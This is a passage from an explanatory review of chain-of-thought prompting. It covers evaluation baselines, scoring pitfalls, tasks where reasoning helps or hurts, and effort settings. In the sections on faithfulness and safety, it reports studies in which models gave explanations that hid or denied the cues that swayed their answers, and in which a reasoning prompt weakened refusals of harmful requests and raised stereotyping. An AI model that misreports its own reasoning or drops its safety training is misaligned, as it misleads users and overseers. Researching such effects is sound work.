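The main experiment covered 29 open models from five families, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. Each model answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard in all three conditions, except that the BIG-Bench Hard results cover only 28 models. Every condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout. After finishing their other analyses, the researchers checked whether the findings held on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

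The requested baseline is the most common. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning.

### Models that show their working anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it has more than 16 tokens, and write $w$ for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On average, $w$ was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

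Stricter instructions helped only partly. The models still answered GSM8K questions at length a third of the time when told "Do not show any working under any circumstances", compared with almost always when given no instruction about working.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Another model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, for instance by restating the question. Short answers almost never contained a step, so $w$ is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

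Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behavior in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. With thinking modes off or at their lowest setting, 99.7% of responses to GSM8K and MATH questions contained visible reasoning. An instruction to answer directly without reasoning lowered the share to 62.0%. On yes-or-no questions, the same instruction lowered the share from 5.2% to 0.1%.

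The answer format affects how often a model reasons visibly, even when the problems stay the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics questions for Qwen3 32B. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the original questions, 90% when it had to produce the answer without options, and 37% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. A model asked for a direct answer is therefore more likely to give one on a yes-or-no test than on an open mathematics problem.

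### How the baseline changes the gain

The clearest case is Qwen4-Max, a commercial Alibaba model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate model they tested on both mathematics benchmarks. On 398 MATH-500 questions, each asked with eight templates, chain of thought scored 2.7 points higher than the model's requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points higher than its forced answers (12.5 to 19.5).

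Both numbers are right. The first is what a user gains by asking for steps instead of the answer alone, while the second is closer to what written reasoning adds for this model. When asked for the answer alone, the model still gave long answers 79% of the time, and all of the long answers that the judge model read contained a reasoning step. The 2.7 points therefore don't show that the model hardly needs written reasoning.

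Because $w$ differs so much between models, the baseline also affects which models seem to gain most. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more under each baseline. Switching the baseline reversed the order for 20% of the pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of these pairs were close to begin with, but on MATH-500, the order also changed for 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines.

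The requested baseline also hides some of the benefit to stronger models. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points higher forced accuracy tended to gain about 11 points more from chain of thought, measured against its forced answers. When requested answers were used for both accuracy and gain, the difference was 0.3 points. Some published claims about which models benefit may therefore partly reflect how the researchers got their direct answers. For example, a team at the Wharton School concluded that chain of thought mostly helps models that don't reason unprompted.

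### A correction that needs only answer lengths

Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, $F$ its forced accuracy and $R$ its requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

$$R = wC + (1-w)F,$$

and the gain over the requested baseline is

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F).$$

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max, $w$ is 0.79 and $C - F$ is 16.0 points, so

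$$(1 - 0.79) \times 16.0 = 0.21 \times 16.0 \approx 3.4.$$

This is close to the measured 2.7 points and within its 95% interval, so the long answers account for most of the difference between the two gains.

Running the correction backward, by dividing the requested gain by $1 - w$ to estimate the forced gain, is much less reliable. Dividing 2.7 by 0.21 gives 12.9 points instead of 16.0, and any error in the requested gain becomes almost five times as large. For a model that always answers at length, $1 - w$ is zero and the forced gain can't be recovered at all. Finding out what written reasoning adds therefore requires measuring forced answers directly.

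The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. On the same MATH-500 questions, accuracy was 17.7% for forced answers, 38.0% for long requested answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. The long answers' gain over forced answers was thus only about 70% of the chain-of-thought gain, probably because some of them contained no reasoning.

The formula was still useful on mathematics. On MATH-500, ranking models by forced gain put 84 of 406 pairs in the wrong order relative to the target, which was their ranking by requested gain. The correction reduced this number to 24, and on GSM8K it reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring also accepted right answers in the wrong format.

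It failed on HotpotQA, where it left 88 pairs in the wrong order compared with 84 without it. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so an answer can run past 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. A cutoff of 64 tokens didn't solve the problem, because it missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning. Chain of thought also added very little on this benchmark, so even small errors could change the order of two models.

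### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on how the result will be used. A company that will ask its model for the final answer, without restricting what else it writes, should measure the gain over requested answers, since its customers would otherwise get those. A researcher who wants to know what written reasoning contributes should measure the gain over forced answers.

Choosing the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chain of thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use it on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team used requested answers in practice but chose by forced gains, it lost an extra 8.8 points per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.1 on MATH-500. The opposite mistake lost 2 to 3 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split a trial, taking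 half of the direct answers each way. On GSM8K, the split trial lost 1.8 points in the worse of the two cases, compared with 2.8 for the better single-baseline trial.

Forced answers are also flawed, because starting a model's reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which rarely gave long answers on MATH-500, scored 36.2% when it began its own reply and 50.7% when a program began it, an improvement that removing written reasoning can't explain.

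By contrast, Lei and colleagues found that four models' average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8% when the reply was started with the opening of an answer box. They didn't cut the replies short, but they scored only the first box. Some models left it empty, never closed it or did their reasoning inside it, and others gave a different answer later. Part of the 51-point drop may therefore come from confusion about the format. It helps to read some of the replies before trusting the score from a forced baseline.

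### Examples that stop the reasoning

Answer-only examples can also act as a partly forced baseline. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K questions, with answers but no reasoning, before the real question, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 in the forced baseline. So they slightly improved the models' direct answers, but they also kept the models from reasoning, which would have helped more.

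This makes it hard to compare gains across the years. Wei and colleagues used such examples as their baseline in 2022, and Kojima and colleagues scored only the first number after the answer prompt, so any later reasoning couldn't help. Both baselines were probably closer to forced answers than to the requested answers common today. The gains of 39 points for PaLM 540B and 2.7 points for Qwen4-Max therefore differ partly because they were measured against different kinds of baseline.

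### Testing a prompt step by step

**The parser needs fixing before prompts are compared.** Otherwise, a change of format can easily look like a change in ability. Ariel and colleagues found that one large Qwen model usually left out the required box when it answered GSM8K questions directly. Chain of thought appeared to add 85.4 points under strict scoring, but only 56.8 when the scoring accepted answers outside the box. On BIG-Bench Hard, five answer-only examples seemed to raise accuracy by 21.7 points, but the gain fell to 1.4 points when the scoring ignored format.

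Such failures are common. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and scored them with pattern-matching rules. Llama 3 70B broke the format on more than 60% of the open mathematics questions, which helped make its measured accuracy 30 points too low. A scoring error on GSM8K has also made zero-shot prompts look worse than they were.

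The remedy is to apply the same parser to both conditions, read a few dozen of the outputs it marks wrong, and report how many outputs it couldn't parse. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a paper on making models write more briefly, sensibly leaves out any accuracy gain when the parser could parse fewer than 95% of the baseline answers, because shorter outputs can score higher just by being easier to parse. Of its 80 test cases, 45 fell below that threshold.

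A report of the gain should state the baseline exactly: the wording of the request, any examples, the token limit and whether a program started the reply. It should also give $w$, which can be measured without an answer key. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, 50 mathematics questions were enough to estimate $w$, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the full count.

**Measuring the gain correctly takes several templates.** *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) describes an easy way to get them, which is to have a language model paraphrase the original prompt into a dozen versions. The request for a direct answer needs the most variation. Across the 29 open models on GSM8K, rewording that request changed which of two models gained more for 13% of the pairs, while rewording the trigger phrase did so for less than 2%.

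**Report the number of questions and the error.** Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which uses the same questions for both conditions. If $b$ of $N$ questions are right only with the new prompt and $c$ only with the old one, the gain is $(b-c)/N$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose that, out of 200 questions, a model gets 20 right only with chain of thought and 10 right only when it answers directly. The gain is 5 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the 95% interval is about −0.3 to 10.3, and chance could explain the result. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval is 2.6 to 7.4.

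Averaging several sampled answers per question also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Eight templates applied to 398 questions give 3,184 answers per condition, but these answers are not independent, because a question that is hard under one template is probably hard under all eight. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Averaging each question's scores first, then calculating the standard error across questions, deals with the problem.

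**A correct measurement includes token counts for both conditions.** The counts show how many extra tokens the gain took and reveal outputs that hit the length limit. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 55.3% on GSM8K with its built-in reasoning mode on, and 96.3% with the mode off and the trigger phrase added. But 42.2% of its outputs in reasoning mode had reached the limit of 30,720 tokens, and these counted as wrong. About 96% of the outputs it finished were right.

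## Deciding when to ask for written reasoning

The most reliable way to decide whether to ask a model for written reasoning is to measure how much it improves the answers to one's own questions. When that is too much work, the type of task is a fairly good guide. The decision also depends on the model, since many now reason without being asked, and on how much harm a misleading explanation could do.

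### Mathematics and logic gain the most

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Across the 1,218 comparisons in these papers, the average gain from chain of thought differed sharply by type of task.

| Type of task | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | 14.2 |
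| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Symbolic reasoning here means following rules that a program could also follow, such as sorting words or tracking coin flips. Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point gain as a success, because chain of thought takes more computation. Combining direct answers from several prompts might have improved results as much with the same amount of computation.

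Published comparisons may overstate the method's benefits, since researchers tend to test a technique on tasks that suit it. Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. For their baseline, they told the models to answer immediately and checked that the answers came early in the output, a stricter standard than most. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made almost no difference on tests of everyday knowledge, language understanding and reading comprehension.

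Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, common sense or looser kinds of reasoning, which makes 182 comparisons across the 14 models. Chain of thought brought a significant gain in 59 of these, including 26 on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two collections of exam questions in many subjects, including mathematics. StrategyQA improved for ten models, which is a little surprising because the gain Kojima and colleagues reported on it disappeared with a better answer prompt. But its questions do need several steps, and the newer models may be better at carrying them out.

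Sprague and colleagues separated MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. A prompt writer can't apply this test in advance, because the sign may appear only after the model has started calculating. A rough substitute is to ask whether a person would want pen and paper to answer the question.

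Chain of thought could help with such problems by improving the plan or by improving the calculation. One GSM8K problem says that Courtney counted 48 people at an event and that this was 20% too many. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a short program and then compared three ways of finishing:

- When the model gave its answer straight from the plan, it often missed most of the gain.
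- When it worked through the plan step by step, it did much better, especially on mathematics.
- When a Python interpreter ran the program, accuracy was higher still in most cases.

The paper found similar results on logic problems when it used a theorem prover instead of Python. This suggests that the written steps help mainly with calculation, which these tools do better. The paper calls chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to them. If a model can run code, that is probably worth trying before adjusting the wording of a trigger phrase.

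### When reasoning makes answers worse

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they reason in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six of these tasks, and on three the models also did clearly worse when they reasoned in writing.

In one task, the model labels ten vehicles and is given the right label after each guess. It repeats the list until it completes a pass without mistakes or has finished 15 passes. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has its own color. The earlier answers stay in the prompt, so the model only has to use the color to look up the label. GPT-4o usually got everything right on its second or third pass when it answered directly, but with chain of thought it got stuck at about eight out of ten, roughly the score from always using the 80% feature.

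Another task is to match a face to one of several photographs, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. This table shows accuracy for the faces and the average number of passes for the vehicles, where fewer is better.

| Model | Faces, direct | Faces, chain of thought | Passes, direct | Passes, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
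| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 | – | – |

The largest drop in accuracy came from an artificial grammar task, in which the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow them. GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers and 62.5% with chain of thought. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers, but this compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much the reasoning itself lowered o1-preview's accuracy.

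Chain of thought doesn't always hurt models on tasks where thinking aloud hurts people. When the task was to spot logical contradictions, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10 to 14 points when the task was to choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features.

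Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning hurts a model only if the model shares the limitation that causes trouble for people. For example, people forget long lists of apartment features, while a model has the whole list in its prompt. This is sensible, but such differences are easier to point out after seeing the results. In the final version, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the effects on these last three tasks as mixed. In practice, written reasoning is suspect when the pattern is hard to put into words or when a tidy rule has many exceptions.

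*BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, finds similar problems when models reason at length. Extended thinking hurts on some questions about simple physics, where the model sometimes starts with the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. It helps with questions about what a speaker means.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers theory-of-mind questions, which are about what somebody believes or intends. Long reasoning tended to go with wrong answers, and moderate amounts worked best. This could be partly because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, but limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself does some of the harm. Models also tended to work backward from the answer options to justify one of them. Having them reason first and then look for a matching option helped.

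### Small models that write code

The same instruction can help one version of a model and hurt another. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) put "Think step by step" in a comment before programming problems. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder both as a base model, which only continues text, and as an instruct model, which is further trained to follow instructions. They measured the percentage of HumanEval's 164 problems that each version solved.

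| Size | Base, direct | Base, chain of thought | Instruct, direct | Instruct, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

The smallest instruct model solved 25 fewer problems when told to think. The loss was much smaller on two other sets of programming problems, at 3.6 and 2.6 points, and the 2.6-point loss could be due to chance. The instruction made no significant difference to the instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

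A 512-token limit caused some of the drop in accuracy. With the instruction, the limit cut off 9.1% of the small instruct model's outputs, up from 1.2%, and all of those outputs failed. The cutoff can't be the main cause, although the paper's abstract presents it as the mechanism, because accuracy also fell from 66.7% to 52.3% among outputs that fit within the limit. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to write explanations that interfere with the code.

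Chain of thought had no significant effect on either version of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a model of similar size, so a small instruction-tuned model won't necessarily do worse with it. Someone running a small code model on a laptop would do well to test it with and without chain of thought. The choice of model matters far more than whether the prompt asks for reasoning, since the smallest instruct model answering directly beat the largest base model using chain of thought by 20 points.

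### Higher averages and less consistent answers

A model can improve on average and still become less dependable. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues show this in the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 8, 2025) by asking each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times with every prompt.

The study compared three prompts. The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The chain-of-thought prompt was "Think step by step." The default prompt added no instruction and dropped the required answer format. The study measured average accuracy and counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials, in at least 90% of them and in at least 51%.

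Suppose a test has two questions. When a model answers directly, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. With chain of thought, it gets the first right 24 times out of 25 and the second right 15 times out of 25.

| Measure | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 78% |
| Right in at least 51% of trials | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Right in all 25 trials | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

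Something similar happened with several of the models. The next table shows the difference between "Think step by step" and the direct prompt, in percentage points. The last three models in the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant drop |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
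| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant drop |
| o3-mini | +2.9 | No notable change |
| o4-mini | +3.1 | No notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered more questions correctly on average, but the number of questions it always answered correctly fell by 34. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that number fell by 26, and its score at the 90% threshold fell by 7.1 points. The only other notable change among the reasoning models was a gain of 5.6 points for o4-mini at the 51% threshold.

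The right measure depends on the use. Average accuracy suits somebody who asks a question once. A company whose software must handle the same case correctly every day needs the strict count. A program that takes a majority vote needs the model to answer each question correctly more than half the time, so the 51% threshold best approximates the results it will get.

The phrase also slowed responses. Non-reasoning models took 35% to 600% longer than with the direct prompt, which added about 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds. A gain of 3 points on a reasoning model doesn't seem worth the extra wait.

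For ordinary models, much of the gain from a trigger phrase appears only when it is compared with an instruction not to think. Meincke and colleagues report in their abstract that many recent models already reason without being told to, and that asking them to do so had little effect. With such a model, it is therefore more useful to avoid demanding an immediate answer than to ask for reasoning, unless speed matters more than accuracy.

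These results come from one set of hard science questions and from models that are now old. But Struppek and colleagues also found that extra instructions about how to reason did almost nothing for reasoning models.

### Effort settings in place of the phrase

Developers now offer a setting that controls how much a reasoning model reasons, which is a more direct way to do what the trigger phrase did. In OpenAI's API, the setting is called reasoning effort. As of November 22, 2026, the company's guide listed seven levels and suggested uses for all of them except "minimal".

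| Effort | Suggested uses |
|---|---|
| none | Voice, fast lookup, classification |
| low | Data analysis, drafting, customer support |
| medium | Most work, including coding and research |
| high | Hard debugging and planning |
| xhigh | Security reviews and long research tasks, if tests show a clear benefit |
| max | The most complex tasks, after a comparison with xhigh |

Within a level, the models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 25, 2026, the "none" effort level is available on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Models from other developers, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3, have similar controls.

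OpenAI's GPT-6 guide has many sample prompts, on matters such as taking initiative, writing style and how much to test code, but none includes an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI gives different advice for a model that isn't using its built-in reasoning. GPT-5.4's reasoning effort defaults to "none", and for this case *Using GPT-5.4* recommends essentially the 2022 method, encouraging the model to "think" or outline its steps before it answers.

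Reasoning can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI charges for these as output but doesn't show their text. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. If the token limit is too low, the model can reach it before writing a visible answer, and the customer still pays.

When a model hides its reasoning, asking it to show its work produces an explanation written for the user. The user cannot compare this explanation with the hidden reasoning that came before it.

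### Reasons the explanation leaves out

A chain of thought may not show why the model chose its answer, even when all of it is visible. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the real causes of the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested for faithfulness by adding a cue to the prompt that would push the model toward a particular answer, then checking whether the explanation mentioned it.

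The study tested two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0, on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In one version, the options in the worked examples were reordered so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user said they thought a certain option was right, but that option was chosen at random.

One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. With ordinary examples in the prompt, Claude 1.0 wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and correctly answered that the sentence is plausible. When the answer to every example was A, it wrote that the phrase isn't common in soccer and chose A, "implausible". The second explanation doesn't mention the pattern in the examples, and a reader who didn't know soccer might well believe it.

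A user's wrong suggestion had a larger effect. These are the scores without worked examples, on questions where the suggested option was wrong.

| Model | Prompt | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Direct answer | 57.1 | 39.5 | −17.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | Chain of thought | 59.6 | 23.3 | −36.3 |
| Claude 1.0 | Direct answer | 59.2 | 37.3 | −21.9 |
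| Claude 1.0 | Chain of thought | 65.3 | 34.7 | −30.6 |

Chain of thought made text-davinci-003 and Claude more accurate when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer and the prompt had no worked examples, both models did worse with chain of thought than when they answered directly. With three worked examples in the prompt, chain of thought raised accuracy under a wrong suggestion from 35.0% to 51.7% for text-davinci-003 and from 38.9% to 60.1% for Claude.

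Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the added bias, and only one mentioned the bias. In a separate sample of 104 explanations, up to 73% argued for the wrong answer. 15% contained no obvious error, so even a careful reading of the chain of thought would not have exposed the problem in those cases.

Reasoning models haven't clearly solved this problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had demonstrably changed their answer. Such a denial is worse than leaving the hint out of the explanation, because it is false. However, the account is secondhand, and the paper wrongly credits Wei and colleagues with "Let's think step by step", so it is weak support on its own.

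An explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain can be faithful. The argument is strongest for calculations, where the written intermediate results help produce the answer, whatever else influenced it. It is weaker for questions of judgment, where a model could lean toward an answer from the start and then write reasons for it.

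How far to trust a chain of thought depends on what it is used for. It is useful for finding a mistake in a calculation, since a wrong sum is wrong regardless of why the model wrote it, but it is poor evidence that an applicant's name didn't affect a hiring decision. A better check is to change the suspected influence and ask again, for instance by swapping the names, reordering the options or removing the user's opinion. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the difference, the explanation has left out something important.

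### Stereotypes and harmful requests

The trigger phrase made some older models less safe. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, using three sets of questions about stereotypes and 200 requests for harmful instructions.

The stereotype questions can't be answered from the information given, so the correct option is always some version of "unknown". In one, a Mormon man and a Hindu man were talking about their families, and the model had to choose which of them has more than one wife. It correctly answered that there wasn't enough information when prompted directly, but with the trigger phrase it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man.

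This table shows the average change in unbiased answers, in points, and the percentage of harmful requests that each model discouraged.

| Model | Change in unbiased answers | Harmful requests discouraged, direct | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | −11 | 19 | 18 |
| text-davinci-002 | −18 | 19 | 15 |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 | 78 | 25 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the trigger phrase lowered scores by an average of 8.8 points on stereotypes and 19.4 on harmful requests. The second average is misleading because nearly all of the drop comes from text-davinci-003. The two older models seldom discouraged harmful requests even without the phrase, so their scores had little room to fall.

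Better instruction training thus had opposite effects on the two problems. On average, the phrase slightly increased the newest model's share of unbiased answers, although it lowered the model's score in a third of the stereotype tests. The same model had learned to turn down most harmful requests, but the phrase removed most of that improvement.

One possible reason is that the phrase began the model's own reply, as in the method from Kojima and colleagues. A refusal normally starts in the first few words, and this reply had already started as a solution. If this is right, the phrase should do less damage when a user types it as part of a question, but Shaikh and colleagues didn't test that. They suspect more generally that reasoning prompts get around a model's safety training.

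An explicit instruction helped on questions about stereotypes. When the prompt asked for equal treatment of all groups and for the "unknown" option in cases of doubt, the trigger phrase lowered text-davinci-003's score by only about one point on average. It still lowered text-davinci-002's score by nearly 12 points.

Turpin and colleagues partly retested the stereotype result in 2023. They took questions from one of the same collections, added weak evidence against one of two people, and then asked again with the evidence swapped. If a model picks the same person both times, its answer doesn't depend on the evidence. Among such pairs of answers, the share that fitted a stereotype was 1 to 9 points lower with chain of thought than with direct answers in seven of eight comparisons. For text-davinci-003, which both teams tested, chain of thought did not generally increase stereotyping in either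 study. The retest didn't include harmful requests, where the original effect was much larger.

This evidence doesn't show how a current model would behave. Anyone who adds a reasoning prompt to a product that gets sensitive questions should take the simple precaution of running the same safety tests with and without it, using the exact prompt the product will use.

### Choosing for a particular case

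| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Calculation or formal logic, and the model can run code | Have it write and run a program |
| Calculation or formal logic, no tools, ordinary model | Ask for steps |
| Everyday knowledge or reading comprehension | Give no instruction about reasoning |
| Faces, hidden patterns, rules with many exceptions | Compare with direct answers first |
| Small code model | Test both ways on one's own problems |
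| Reasoning model | Leave the phrase out and adjust the effort setting |
| Reasoning model with effort at "none" | Try asking for steps |
| The answer has to be right every time | Repeat each test question and count those that are always right |
| Somebody will rely on the stated reasons | Change the suspected influence and ask again |
| Questions about groups of people, or possible harm | Run safety tests with the exact prompt |

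## Deciding whether to include worked examples

Most current models reason in writing without being asked, so worked examples are worth including only if they improve the reasoning or the form of the answer. They usually add nothing on school mathematics. On other tasks they can raise or lower accuracy by 15 points, depending on the model and how well the examples fit the questions.

### Eight examples or none

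*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* compares prompts with and without worked examples on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. It covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral 8B. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, included the instruction "Please reason step by step" and a request to put the final answer in a box. The study therefore measures what examples add to a prompt that already includes an instruction to reason.

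Worked examples seemed to help at first, but this was due to a scoring error in open-source evaluation programs such as OpenCompass. For GSM8K, these programs took the last number in the output as the answer, even though the prompt had asked for the answer in a box. In a problem about Marissa's 12-mile trail, for example, the model boxed the correct speed, 6, but the program recorded 12, which came later in the text. With worked examples, the model was more likely to end with its answer, so the programs were more likely to record it correctly.

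When the researchers changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot prompt scored highest. That comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. The next experiment used the corrected scoring throughout and compared seven ways of choosing eight examples: Fu and colleagues' rule of taking the most steps, random choice, retrieval of similar questions, the EXPLORA search, and three methods that favor varied examples. Most of the resulting prompts did about as well as the zero-shot prompt or slightly worse.

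On GSM8K, four or six examples chosen by Fu and colleagues' rule beat the zero-shot prompt on two models, but only by about 0.2 points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly every set of examples scored lower than using no examples.

The paper's error counts show that a difference of 0.2 points means little. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 questions were wrong both times, so the examples fixed 92 answers and made 91 correct ones wrong. By the usual formula for paired comparisons, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point.

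Examples still clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. They didn't help Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is much smaller than the two 7B models, so size can't be the only reason for the difference. The researchers suggest that newer models have already learned this kind of reasoning from step-by-step solutions in their training data. That would also explain why examples helped the models of 2022 so much.

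### Whether the content of the examples matters

Perhaps the usual examples are too simple for strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested this by replacing their solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max. In one problem, Kalinda places 4 puzzle pieces a minute and her mother places half as many, and the task is to find how long they need for a 360-piece puzzle. R1 rereads the question and checks the rates before it answers one hour. Examples with these longer solutions generally worked better than the usual eight examples, but they rarely beat the zero-shot prompt.

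The researchers then damaged the solutions by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, and Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did slightly better when half of the tokens were "XXX".

The paper's conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples goes too far, since the examples changed whether Llama 3.1 8B got the answer right on 183 questions. It seems safer to say that the content of the solutions made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models in the noise test. The paper also shows that one of these models puts low attention weights on the examples when it computes new tokens, but low weights spread over a long text can still add up.

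### Correct examples that do harm

Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy even when their answers are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in the examples while keeping every answer correct. They added irrelevant numbers to some word problems, such as the weight of the marbles in a question about how many there are. With 16 such examples, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the harder problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, although the test questions contained no distractions. The 13B and 70B versions did about as well as before.

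The same thing happened when the models had to label sentences as positive or negative. Qiu and colleagues edited the 32 examples to reverse their meaning, often by adding a negation, as in "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful." They updated the labels to match and tested the models on sentences edited in the same way.

| Model | Examples | Ordinary test sentences | Edited test sentences |
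|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| | Ordinary | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| | Edited | 56.9 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| | Ordinary | 100.0 | 46.1 |
| | Edited | 92.0 | 93.9 |

Ordinary examples lowered the score of Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model, by 38 points on the edited sentences. Each kind of example works best on sentences of the same kind. These examples contain no reasoning, but the lesson probably applies to worked examples too. If customers write long questions full of irrelevant detail, the examples should use similar questions.

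The results were much more favorable on logic puzzles when prompts included eight worked examples. Qiu and colleagues tested 12 models at three levels of difficulty, and ordinary examples beat the zero-shot prompt in 33 of the 36 comparisons. These are some of the scores on the hardest puzzles.

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples with distracting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
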